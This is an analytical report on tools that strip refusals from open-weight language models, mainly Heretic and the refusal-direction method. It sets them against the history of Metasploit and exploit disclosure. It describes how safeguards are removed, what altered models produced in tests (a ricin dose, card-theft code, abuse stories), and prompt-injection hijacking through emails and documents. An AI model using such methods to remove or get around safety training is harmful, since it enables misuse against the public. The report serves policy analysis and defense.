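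Meanwhile, GLM models had become better at building exploits. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, Mythos 6%, and GLM-5.2 0%.

CAISI put GLM-5.3 further behind. Its assessment, published on September 17, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best American models. When CAISI ran the same test of browser exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Both evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure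 ability, so neither comparison shows what ordinary customers could get from those models. Whichever estimate is closer, GLM-5.3 was a much better hacking tool than its predecessor, and its refusals were still easy to remove.

### How much credit published tools deserve

Researchers have learned far more about open-weight safeguards since 2023, much of it from published attacks. Detailed descriptions of the defenses and of earlier attacks allowed outside teams to show that tamper-resistant training was weaker than claimed. Without those re-evaluations, developers might have relied on safeguards that did not work, and researchers would have had less reason to try filtering.

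Most of that credit belongs to papers and research code rather than packaged tools. The main re-evaluation of tamper-resistant training dates from 2024, before FAR.AI's toolkit existed. *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, weeks after the toolkit, so O'Brien and colleagues must have begun training their models well before the toolkit's release. FAR.AI also adapted one of its two removal methods from an earlier paper by Arditi and colleagues. Packaged tools may matter more in future if researchers adopt TamperBench as a common test, as they adopted AutoAttack, but TamperBench is too recent to judge.

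People who might be harmed by a misused model have gained much less. Any developer has been able to run FAR.AI's toolkit for free since July 2025. Yet in March 2026, Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. OpenAI, the only exception they named, had designed its own tests. Chang and colleagues noted that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious retraining less likely, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in their technical reports.

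*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI who saw Z.ai's two-week delay as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China is becoming more sophisticated. Anthropic's results six weeks later suggest that this extra care had not yet produced refusals that withstand attacks.

Developers also have weak commercial reasons to act. A tamper-resistant safeguard can make a model worse at ordinary work, and the people who download models rarely ask for one. An attack tool can reveal that a model's refusals are fragile, but the developer still has to pay to fix them. Developers of closed services, by contrast, risk their reputation and, since the suspension of Claude Fable 5, their access to the market.

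The incentives are better for defenses that users want to keep, such as protection against hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI system reading it acts against its own user. A company that uses an open-weight model to handle its mail doesn't want to remove this protection, so the protection doesn't need to be tamper-resistant. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, placing them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. Public attacks may well have helped, since a developer can train a model against them and everyone who downloads it then gets the protection. CAISI's tests can't show whether Z.ai achieved GLM-5.2's resistance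 this way.

Some benefits may also take longer to appear. A study of data filtering published in August 2025 could influence only models whose main training began after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 14 months after the study, about when one would expect the first results. The timing is consistent with Moonshot having learned from the research, but the company could have thought of filtering on its own, because removing text that teaches cyberattacks is an obvious precaution for anyone about to publish a model that scores 90% on a hacking test.

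## What a packaged tool adds to what attackers could already do

Publishing attacks has so far done little to make open-weight models harder to misuse, so whether it has done more harm than good depends largely on how much it has helped attackers. One attack began as a research finding in 2024, was released as a tool in 2025, and had been used to alter thousands of models by 2026.

### From a finding to a finished model

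Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. In the interpretability paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated how models come to refuse requests, which was poorly understood. They examined 13 popular open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and traced refusal in every model to a single feature of its internal activity. Anyone who could interfere with that feature could turn the refusals off.

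Readers of the paper still had to do a good deal of work to alter a model. The AI security company 10a Labs reports in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that before November 2025 this work required programming skill and a working knowledge of a model's internals. It did not require much money. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used a different method, retraining, to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had previously refused. The team needed 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

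Heretic, a tool Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, does the work automatically. Michigan Public reports that it takes two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Users don't have to know what the program is doing, or even that the 2024 paper exists. Someone who downloads a model that another person has already altered doesn't have to run the tool either.

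| What somebody publishes | Skill the user still needs | Time to remove the refusals | Cost of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research finding | Turning a paper into working code | Depends on the person | Computing, plus the cost of failed attempts |
| Research code | Programming and some knowledge of a model's internals | About an hour of computing for a small model, plus preparation | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 |
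| A one-step tool | Following short instructions | Minutes for many models | Little or nothing for models that fit on the user's computer |
| An altered model | Downloading and running a model | None | None |

For small models, the tool mainly reduces the skill an attacker needs. For the largest models, the computing is expensive. Anthropic spent $4,400 on about 2,200 hours of processor time to alter GLM-5.3, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (2026). Anyone who later uses a finished copy of the altered model avoids that expense.

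Heretic helps people who make altered models for others, and people who want an altered version that nobody has made yet. For popular models, the wait for an altered version is short. Weidmann said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### What changed after Heretic

10a Labs measured the change in the supply of altered models by searching Hugging Face for repositories (the pages where people publish models) that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used an AI model to sort the 17,727 candidates, and counted original altered models separately from copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers.

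People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool accounted for 132 models in November 2025, or 55.5% of that month's total, and for 54% of new originals in early 2026.

Heretic may have caused only part of the nearly fourfold rise, from 89 altered models a month to 338. If people used it to make 54% of the 338, or about 183, then about 155 came from other or unidentified methods. That is well above 89, so production was growing for other reasons too, perhaps because there were more open-weight models to alter. By this estimate, Heretic roughly doubled the number of models people would otherwise have published. The true effect would be smaller if some of its users would have made their models with older methods anyway, and larger if many of the unidentified models also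 came from Heretic.

The tool also seems to have brought in new people. The number of accounts that had published an altered model grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users published 4.6 models each on average, and 48.7% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used retraining methods. These figures support the view that packaging matters, but they cover only people who publish their models, and nobody knows how many have used Heretic privately.

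Weidmann has claimed that two thirds of altered models were made with Heretic. The count by 10a Labs supports a lower share, slightly more than half of new originals and about a quarter of all originals published since January 2024. The claim could still be true of recent production, because the published descriptions of 38% of the originals don't identify the tool, and Heretic's share may have grown since March 2026.

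The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a *Financial Times* investigation, gives Weidmann's own figures for May 2026 of more than 3,500 models made with Heretic and 13 million downloads. The model count is a little under 60% of the roughly 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face that month, and several times what 10a Labs' figures imply for early March. Either Weidmann's total includes repackaged copies or production sped up sharply in the spring, which may well have happened, since Heretic became much more popular on GitHub after February.

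The original Heretic repository was archived in November 2026, which leaves the code available but closes it to further changes. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that by April, GitHub users had already made 1,781 forks, copies that their owners can develop separately. Archiving the original does not affect those forks, and the existing code still works on the models it already supports.

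### How many altered models there are

Published counts of altered models depend heavily on the method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, started from a few known altered models and used machine learning to find similar ones among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj searched the site for words such as "uncensored" in names, tags and descriptions. Stokel-Walker gives a figure for July 2026 based on the tags "uncensored", "heretic" and "abliterated", the last being hobbyists' word for a model with its refusals removed.

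| Source | Period | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Machine learning from known examples | 11,598 models |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 repositories |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords, known publishers and sorting by an AI model | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Tags | Over 6,500 models |

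The studies in the table counted different things, so their figures of 11,598 and 6,500 do not show a decline. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models for ordinary games and storytelling, so some of the 8,608 may never have had their refusals removed. A count based on tags misses any altered model that its publisher did not tag as such. Trends within a single study are more reliable. Lin and colleagues found that the number of newly created altered models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, before Heretic existed.

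Download counts are an even less reliable measure of the number of users. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face publishes download totals for each repository but not how many people downloaded from it. Someone who rents a new server each day may download the same model every time, while thousands of people may use a single copy through a hosting company. Weidmann's 13 million downloads show considerable demand, but they could represent far fewer people.

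### What people build with altered models

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

That growth began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's library had made altered models available with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use one family of altered models that predates Heretic, mainly because Ollama's library offers it.

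Programmers thus had enough altered models before Heretic, but the difficulty of running one held them back. This weakens the case that Heretic in particular increased misuse. It also strengthens the broader argument that convenience matters, because use grew once altered models became easy to run. The data end in early March 2026, too soon to show any later effect of Heretic on these projects.

10a Labs classified 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. An AI model did the sorting, and 10a Labs did not check it against human judgments. Most of the projects also seem to be small. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of about seven each. A project advertised as a malware generator is evidence of what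 its author intended, but it may have no users and its malware may not work.

Some people use an altered model without downloading it. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned one from an established maker and sells access to it, along with access to a model altered with Heretic. Its customers don't need a suitable computer or to know how to run a model. Hobbyists then repackaged the commissioned model 73 times.

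### The *Financial Times* and Alice investigation

A journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, in one of several tests that the *Financial Times* carried out with the AI security company Alice and published in May 2026. The altered Llama gave the lethal dose of the poison ricin, which the original would not discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about using a toxic gas against a crowd, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories of child sexual abuse.

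The examples differ in how much they add to what people could already find. Reference works print the lethal dose of ricin, so that answer saved a reader little more than a search. Working code for theft saves more effort, and abusive stories are harmful even if they contain no information.

Orr, Alice's chief technology officer, had described a larger test in April, in which Alice used Heretic on six models and gave each one 110 dangerous requests on subjects including weapons, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. One had refused every request before the change and complied with every request afterward, and Orr concluded that the strength of a model's original safety training made no difference. In 2025, Sokhansanj had found that a selection of altered models complied with 74.1% of requests on average, compared with 18.8%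 for unaltered models. The two studies used different requests, so comparing their results doesn't establish whether Heretic works better than earlier methods. Both studies measured whether a model answers, which is easier to establish than whether the answer would help somebody cause harm.

The companies disputed little of the factual account. Google called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Alice had not notified Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings with the newspaper, though notifying them could not have protected copies people had already downloaded.

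Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removing safeguards once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Alan Woodward was more concerned about the distribution of finished models. He told Stokel-Walker it was "not altogether helpful that they're available to one and all" and suggested that somebody talk to Hugging Face about it. Weidmann does not see removing refusals as harmful in itself, and Arditi is undecided.

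### Hugging Face's policy and its removals

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do these things on request, but its maker may not have designed it for them. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the maker's purpose, and the clearest evidence of that purpose is often the maker's description of the model.

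Hugging Face has not applied even this test consistently. In early October 2026 it removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found other altered models from the same publisher still on the site, including another GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Another publisher described its own version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, it had labeled only 16.52% of the altered models as not suitable for all audiences, and such a label warns users but leaves the model available.

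GitHub, which hosts the removal tools, has a different rule. It bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks in progress, but permits code that people could use to develop malware or exploits, because such code has educational value. Heretic fits GitHub's rule more easily than an altered model advertised for hacking fits Hugging Face's.

Copies would complicate stricter enforcement. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original altered model 2.4 times on average. One account with 936 such copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the study, but versions of its models remained elsewhere. Removing originals is especially ineffective because more than a thousand accounts produce them. By contrast, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so action against those accounts would affect many more downloads, but it could also affect legitimate users. One of the three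 had converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them altered to remove refusals.

### Evidence of harm

Altered models are plentiful and easy to get, but it is much harder to show that they have caused serious harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued on October 6, 2026 that little had visibly changed since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier. Blanco, summarizing the argument the next day, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert went further and suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden collapse, and the world would have been "more or less fine."

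In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert took such warnings as a forecast that open-weight models with similar abilities would soon cripple essential computer systems, and thought the forecast was turning out to be wrong.

Later that month, a wave of newly disclosed critical software flaws led people to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument on October 30, but admitted to being nervous and said he was not a cybersecurity expert. Lambert now thought "fine" might be too mild a word for a period of expensive and disruptive repair. The wave does not settle the argument either way, because a disclosed flaw shows only that somebody, often a defender, found it. Disclosure does not show that an attacker used the flaw or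 that an open-weight model was involved.

A week before Lambert's first article, Fasano and colleagues judged that the weak safeguards of GLM-5.3 "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Their view and Lambert's can both be correct, although they sound opposed, because Fasano and colleagues were assessing what attackers could do and Lambert was asking what they had visibly done. Attackers must take several steps to get from one to the other. In Lambert's example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an experimental website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to get victims to visit the site and then make some use of their files.

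According to Blanco, Lambert also pointed out that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Much of that information comes from the companies that run those models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could describe the group's targets, its tools, the stages at which it used Claude, and how it rebuilt its malware when security products detected it.

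Nobody could compile such a report about a model running on an attacker's own computer. Z.ai, Hugging Face and the maker of a removal tool have no record of the attacker's requests. The victim may discover the break-in, but the stolen files or malicious code seldom show which model the attacker used. Documented attacks would therefore mostly involve closed services even if criminals used open-weight models just as often.

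A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose attackers carry out 20 serious operations with a model, and each has the same independent chance p of being publicly traced to it. The chance that the public hears of none is

(1 − p)²⁰.

If p is 50% for a closed service, the chance of complete silence is about one in a million, compared with about 36% if p is 5% for a downloaded model. Silence would therefore be strong evidence that the 20 operations had not happened with the closed service, but only weak evidence with the downloaded model. A month is also short, because investigators may take much longer to discover an attack and work out how it was done.

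The lack of reported harm from GLM-5.3 is evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, because widespread failures of hospitals, banks or power supplies would have been obvious even if nobody could identify the model behind them. It is much weaker evidence about fraud, theft or espionage, which can increase considerably without anyone noticing the tools involved.

Anthropic's records also have gaps. The company found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which is more informative than an absence of reports about a downloaded model because Anthropic could monitor how its own models were used. But Mythos was restricted to trusted users, and Fable was available for less than three months of the period, with an interruption. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects. For example, one criminal group used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so its requests came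 through a victim's account.

Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not necessarily be evidence against publishing removal tools. The original model complied with many of the malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, so the attacker might not have needed an altered copy. An attacker who did use an altered copy might have been able to make it without a packaged tool.

### What data would settle the question

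Hugging Face may be able to supply the most useful figures on access. Its public totals don't show whether the growth in downloads comes from new people or from the same people trying more models. Anonymous counts of distinct users before and after Heretic's release would show whether the tool widened access to altered models, but not what people did with them.

Police could use seized computers to see whether altered models helped suspects commit crimes. They would need to record whether each suspect had an altered model, where it came from and what the suspect had asked it. Knowing whether the suspect altered the model or downloaded it already altered would be especially useful, because it would separate the effect of the tool from the effect of people sharing models altered with it. Police would also have to record cases in which they found no altered model, or the results would exaggerate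 how common these models are.

Incident reports could include similar details, since investigators sometimes recover an attacker's server, and with it the model or a record of the service the attacker used. Companies that host open-weight models could publish counts of the misuse they detect, as Anthropic does for its own models. A sample of attacks that investigators examined in the same way, whatever the model, would be much more informative than a list of cases that companies chose to publish.

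Researchers could measure how much skill a packaged tool saves without waiting for evidence from crimes. They could divide volunteers with little technical training into groups, give each group a paper, research code or a packaged tool, and count how many people produced a working altered model in a day. To avoid creating a dangerous model, they could use one trained to refuse a harmless topic, such as cooking. If nearly everyone succeeded with the tool and hardly anyone with the code, most of the savings would come from the packaging. If those two groups did about equally well, most of the savings would come from the earlier release of the code.

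## What the history of Metasploit and published exploits shows

Computer security has had free, packaged attack tools since the 1990s, and researchers have measured their effects. Nobody has yet collected similar data for altered AI models. Robey defends publishing jailbreaks with arguments like those security researchers once made about software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe think those arguments depend on conditions that often don't hold for AI.

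### From SATAN to Metasploit

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. It presented the results on web pages that a beginner could read and explained how to fix each problem. Two years earlier, Farmer and Venema had argued that administrators should try to break into their own systems because intruders were already trying. Critics thought the program would mainly help intruders, and some compared it to handing out guns. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics shortly before the release. SATAN caused no known wave of break-ins, and a US Department of Energy security team soon published a program to detect its scans.

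SATAN looked only for known weaknesses. Meanwhile, people who discovered new ones disagreed about whom to tell. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the US government had funded at Carnegie Mellon University since 1988, took reports privately, passed them to the software vendor, and usually warned the public once a patch existed. Many researchers complained that vendors ignored a flaw as long as nobody else knew about it. From 1993 they could publish flaws immediately on the Bugtraq mailing list, sometimes with working exploits, a practice known as full disclosure. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" in 2001. By then CERT/CC had adopted a 45-day limit, after which it would normally publish whether or not the vendor had a patch. Coordinated disclosure on similar terms gradually became the norm.

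H. D. Moore, an American security researcher, released Metasploit, a framework for building and running exploits, in 2003. A user chooses an exploit, which gets into a computer through a particular flaw, and a payload, which determines what happens next. The framework combines the two, so someone who works out how to exploit a new flaw has to write only the exploit, and other people can then use it without understanding how it works. Some Metasploit modules only check whether a computer has a particular flaw.

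Expensive commercial products already did much of what Metasploit does. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) quotes a survey that credited Metasploit with bringing the capability "to the masses" and ranked it fifth among all security tools. Penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their systems, use it routinely, as do many training courses. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept a free version alongside a paid one.

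Metasploit also became a way to measure defenses. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) recalls a mock law that Josh Corman, a security strategist, named after Moore in 2011: "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". An organization that cannot withstand the attacks in Metasploit cannot withstand even unskilled attackers, so defenders can use it as a minimum test, much as designers of image classifiers came to use AutoAttack.

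### Why publication can help either side

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe the attacker's decision with a simple model:

profit = ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck

Here k is the number of attacks, n is the share of computers that have the flaw, θ is the share of those computers that their owners have patched, and ρ is what one successful break-in is worth. The attacker pays C₀ once to write or obtain an exploit, and c for each attack.

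In an invented example, an attacker can try 1,000 computers at 5 cents each, 20% of them have the flaw, and each break-in is worth $10. If nobody has patched, the attacks bring in $2,000. An attacker who has to spend $3,000 writing the exploit would lose $1,050 and won't bother. When somebody publishes the code, that cost falls to almost nothing and the same attacks make a profit of $1,950. They stop being profitable only when owners have patched 97.5% of the vulnerable computers.

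Publishing the code lowers C₀ immediately, while θ rises only as owners install the patch. Publication helps defenders to the extent that it gets the vendor to write the patch faster and owners to install it faster. Researchers have tried to measure both effects, along with the attacks.

### What follows when somebody publishes a flaw

Publication seems to put pressure on vendors. In a 2005 study, Arora and colleagues compared flaws recorded by CERT/CC and a commercial database, and concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. Vendors responded faster when CERT/CC made the disclosure. Another 2005 study found that software firms lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products, which would give them a reason to patch quickly.

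The effect on attackers is harder to determine. In the 2006 study, Arora and colleagues counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are bait computers with no legitimate users. They followed 328 flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Their estimates of how publishing a flaw and releasing a patch changed the daily number of attacks per computer depended heavily on the method.

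| Method | Publishing a flaw with no patch | Patching a flaw already published |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time, compared with other flaws | 0.74 more attacks | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that allows for differences between flaws | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | A sharp rise, then a decline | About 31 fewer |

The three methods give conflicting results on whether patching a known flaw reduces attacks. The figure of 31 is also hard to take literally, since the average unpatched, published flaw in the sample attracted less than one attack per computer per day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, which may be why the results are so unstable. By all three methods, though, publishing a flaw without a patch brings more attacks.

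Attackers can also learn from patches. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch and 16 days after if there was one, probably because attackers can study a patch to see what it repairs. A closed AI service has an advantage here, since attackers cannot inspect a filter that stays on the company's servers.

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015), compares flaws that researchers disclosed to everyone at once with flaws they disclosed first to vendors or security companies. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Disclosing a flaw to everyone at once made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same either way.

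In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra warn against concluding that limited disclosure is better. They think attackers gave up earlier because full disclosure had also sped up countermeasures. But the same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm, because firms that install patches slowly do worse when attacks come early. Ransbotham and Mitra acknowledge that weaker and poorer parts of society may be harmed more. Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once.

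### What follows when somebody publishes working code

Most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) looked up 75,807 recorded flaws in two public collections of exploits. They found exploit code for 3,164 of them, and for about 4.1% of flaws within a year. When code appeared, half of it came within two days, but some exploits took much longer, which raised the average delay to 91 days.

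Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) provides the most direct evidence on what this code does. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and commissioned the research firm Cyentia to analyze its data. The data covered nearly 500 organizations, 13 million computers and other devices, and almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Cyentia compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with those whose code appeared afterward.

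When exploit code was published before the patch, attackers exploited the flaw an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Organizations also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53. Security companies were slower to produce detection signatures, the patterns that let a monitoring system recognize an attack. Cyentia suspected that releasing the code early had disrupted the coordination that normally gets patches and signatures out together.

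The data also show a strong association between public code and attacks in general. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and less than 3% of those without. Among exploited flaws, there was nearly 15 times as much attack activity against those with public code.

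Much of that association may have other causes. People write exploits for easily attacked flaws in widely used software, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Cyentia partly addressed this by comparing only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. The ratio rose to nearly 30, but these flaws still differ in other ways. The 98-day figure has a similar weakness, since an exploit sometimes becomes public before the patch because attackers are already using it. Cyentia tested and rejected two explanations that would have favored publication, but it did not rule out every other explanation. Kenna also had a commercial interest in persuading customers that some flaws need urgent attention.

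Even with these reservations, the results don't support the idea that releasing an exploit before the patch makes organizations fix a flaw faster. They are compatible with the findings of Arora and of Ransbotham and Mitra, who mostly studied the disclosure of flaws. Disclosing a flaw can pressure a vendor without giving every reader a finished attack. Cyentia recommended coordinated disclosure and more time between the patch and the exploit. It praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, for waiting an extra 30 days before publishing full details.

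### Who uses the public tools

Ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers use public and commercial testing tools, including Metasploit. It is harder to establish how much they depend on these tools. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier tried to isolate Metasploit's effect using a network of about 50 honeypot installations in 30 countries, which had been recording attacks for almost four years.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier ran Metasploit's exploits against a laboratory copy of the network's honeypots, recorded the traces that each exploit left, and searched the network's records for similar ones. Attacks peaked within a day or two of an exploit's release and then almost stopped, and some came shortly before the official release. The researchers had expected many unskilled people to try out a new exploit as word of it spread, with attacks rising and falling over days or weeks. They inferred instead that organized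 groups were watching for new modules and immediately trying them against computers all over the world.

The study's method partly produced this pattern. To exclude attacks that only resembled Metasploit's, the researchers mainly kept groups of traces whose activity peaked within five days of a release, so they may have discarded slower and more persistent use. The numbers were also small, with fewer than 500 attacking computers on the busiest day for all the exploits together. Still, the study suggests that easy tools appeal to experts as well as to people without skill, since a finished module saves work. The people who alter AI models and publish the results may likewise be experts who use ready-made tools to save work.

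Public exploits make some attacks easier for capable criminals, but these groups do not always wait for them. According to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks first came to light because attackers were exploiting them before a patch existed. About a third of the flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

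AI has changed the conditions under which all of these findings were made. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026. Another tally put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

The number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of flaws published rose by 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Cornelißen reports that the overall share in VulnCheck's data was still about 1.4% in November.

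This share can mislead because it divides newly exploited flaws of any age by newly published ones. If more flaws are published, the share falls even when attackers exploit as many as before. And if the share stays the same while the total grows, more flaws are being exploited. For example, 1.4% of 48,150 is about 670, while 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400. Garrity also found that the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80, and said that many of the new flaws may yet be exploited.

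Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes a bigger change, concluding that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had almost doubled. The two companies may be counting different things, but both describe defenders with far more to sort through than a year ago. Ransbotham and Mitra's finding about busy periods suggests that full disclosure may be riskier at times like this.

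The volume of published exploit code has also grown. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, yet attackers had exploited only 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Much of the AI-written code did not work, and some of it was fake. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed over 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, 87% of the number for all of 2025. They most often rejected a GitHub repository because it contained no exploit code. A tested module in a maintained framework like Metasploit may be worth more to both attackers and defenders when so much other published exploit code is useless.

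A model that can write a working exploit from a description of a flaw reduces the attacker's effort C₀ even if nobody publishes code. That weakens the case against publishing an individual exploit. It also increases the harm that tools for removing safeguards could do, because a capable model without refusals can produce exploits for many flaws, whereas a Metasploit module works on one.

Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that severity scores are not enough to decide what to fix, and that security teams also need to know which flaws attackers exploit, which systems are exposed and what a break-in would cost the business. A working public exploit can help them choose, because it shows that an attack is practical.

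### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021, this old argument came up again over code on GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018. Hackers had been breaking into Microsoft Exchange, the email software that many organizations run on their own servers, through flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* reports at least 30,000 compromised servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. More groups joined the attacks after Microsoft announced the flaws and released patches.

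About a week after the patches, a security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code that exploited one of the flaws. GitHub removed it within hours. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reports that copies remained available elsewhere, including on GitLab.

Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner, because it allowed exploits for other companies' patched software. Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, defended publishing exploits by citing the value of Metasploit. According to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, Ormandy regretted that nobody can share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But Marcus Hutchins of the security company Kryptos Logic thought GitHub had good reason to remove this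 exploit, and had seen it also remove malicious code aimed at other companies' products.

The removal did not keep a working exploit from attackers for long. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up* (2021) announced three new modules for the Exchange flaws on March 26, about two weeks after the removal. One checked whether a server was vulnerable, one copied mailboxes from it, and one took control of it. Metasploit's developers keep their code on GitHub, so the site was again hosting a working exploit for the same flaws.

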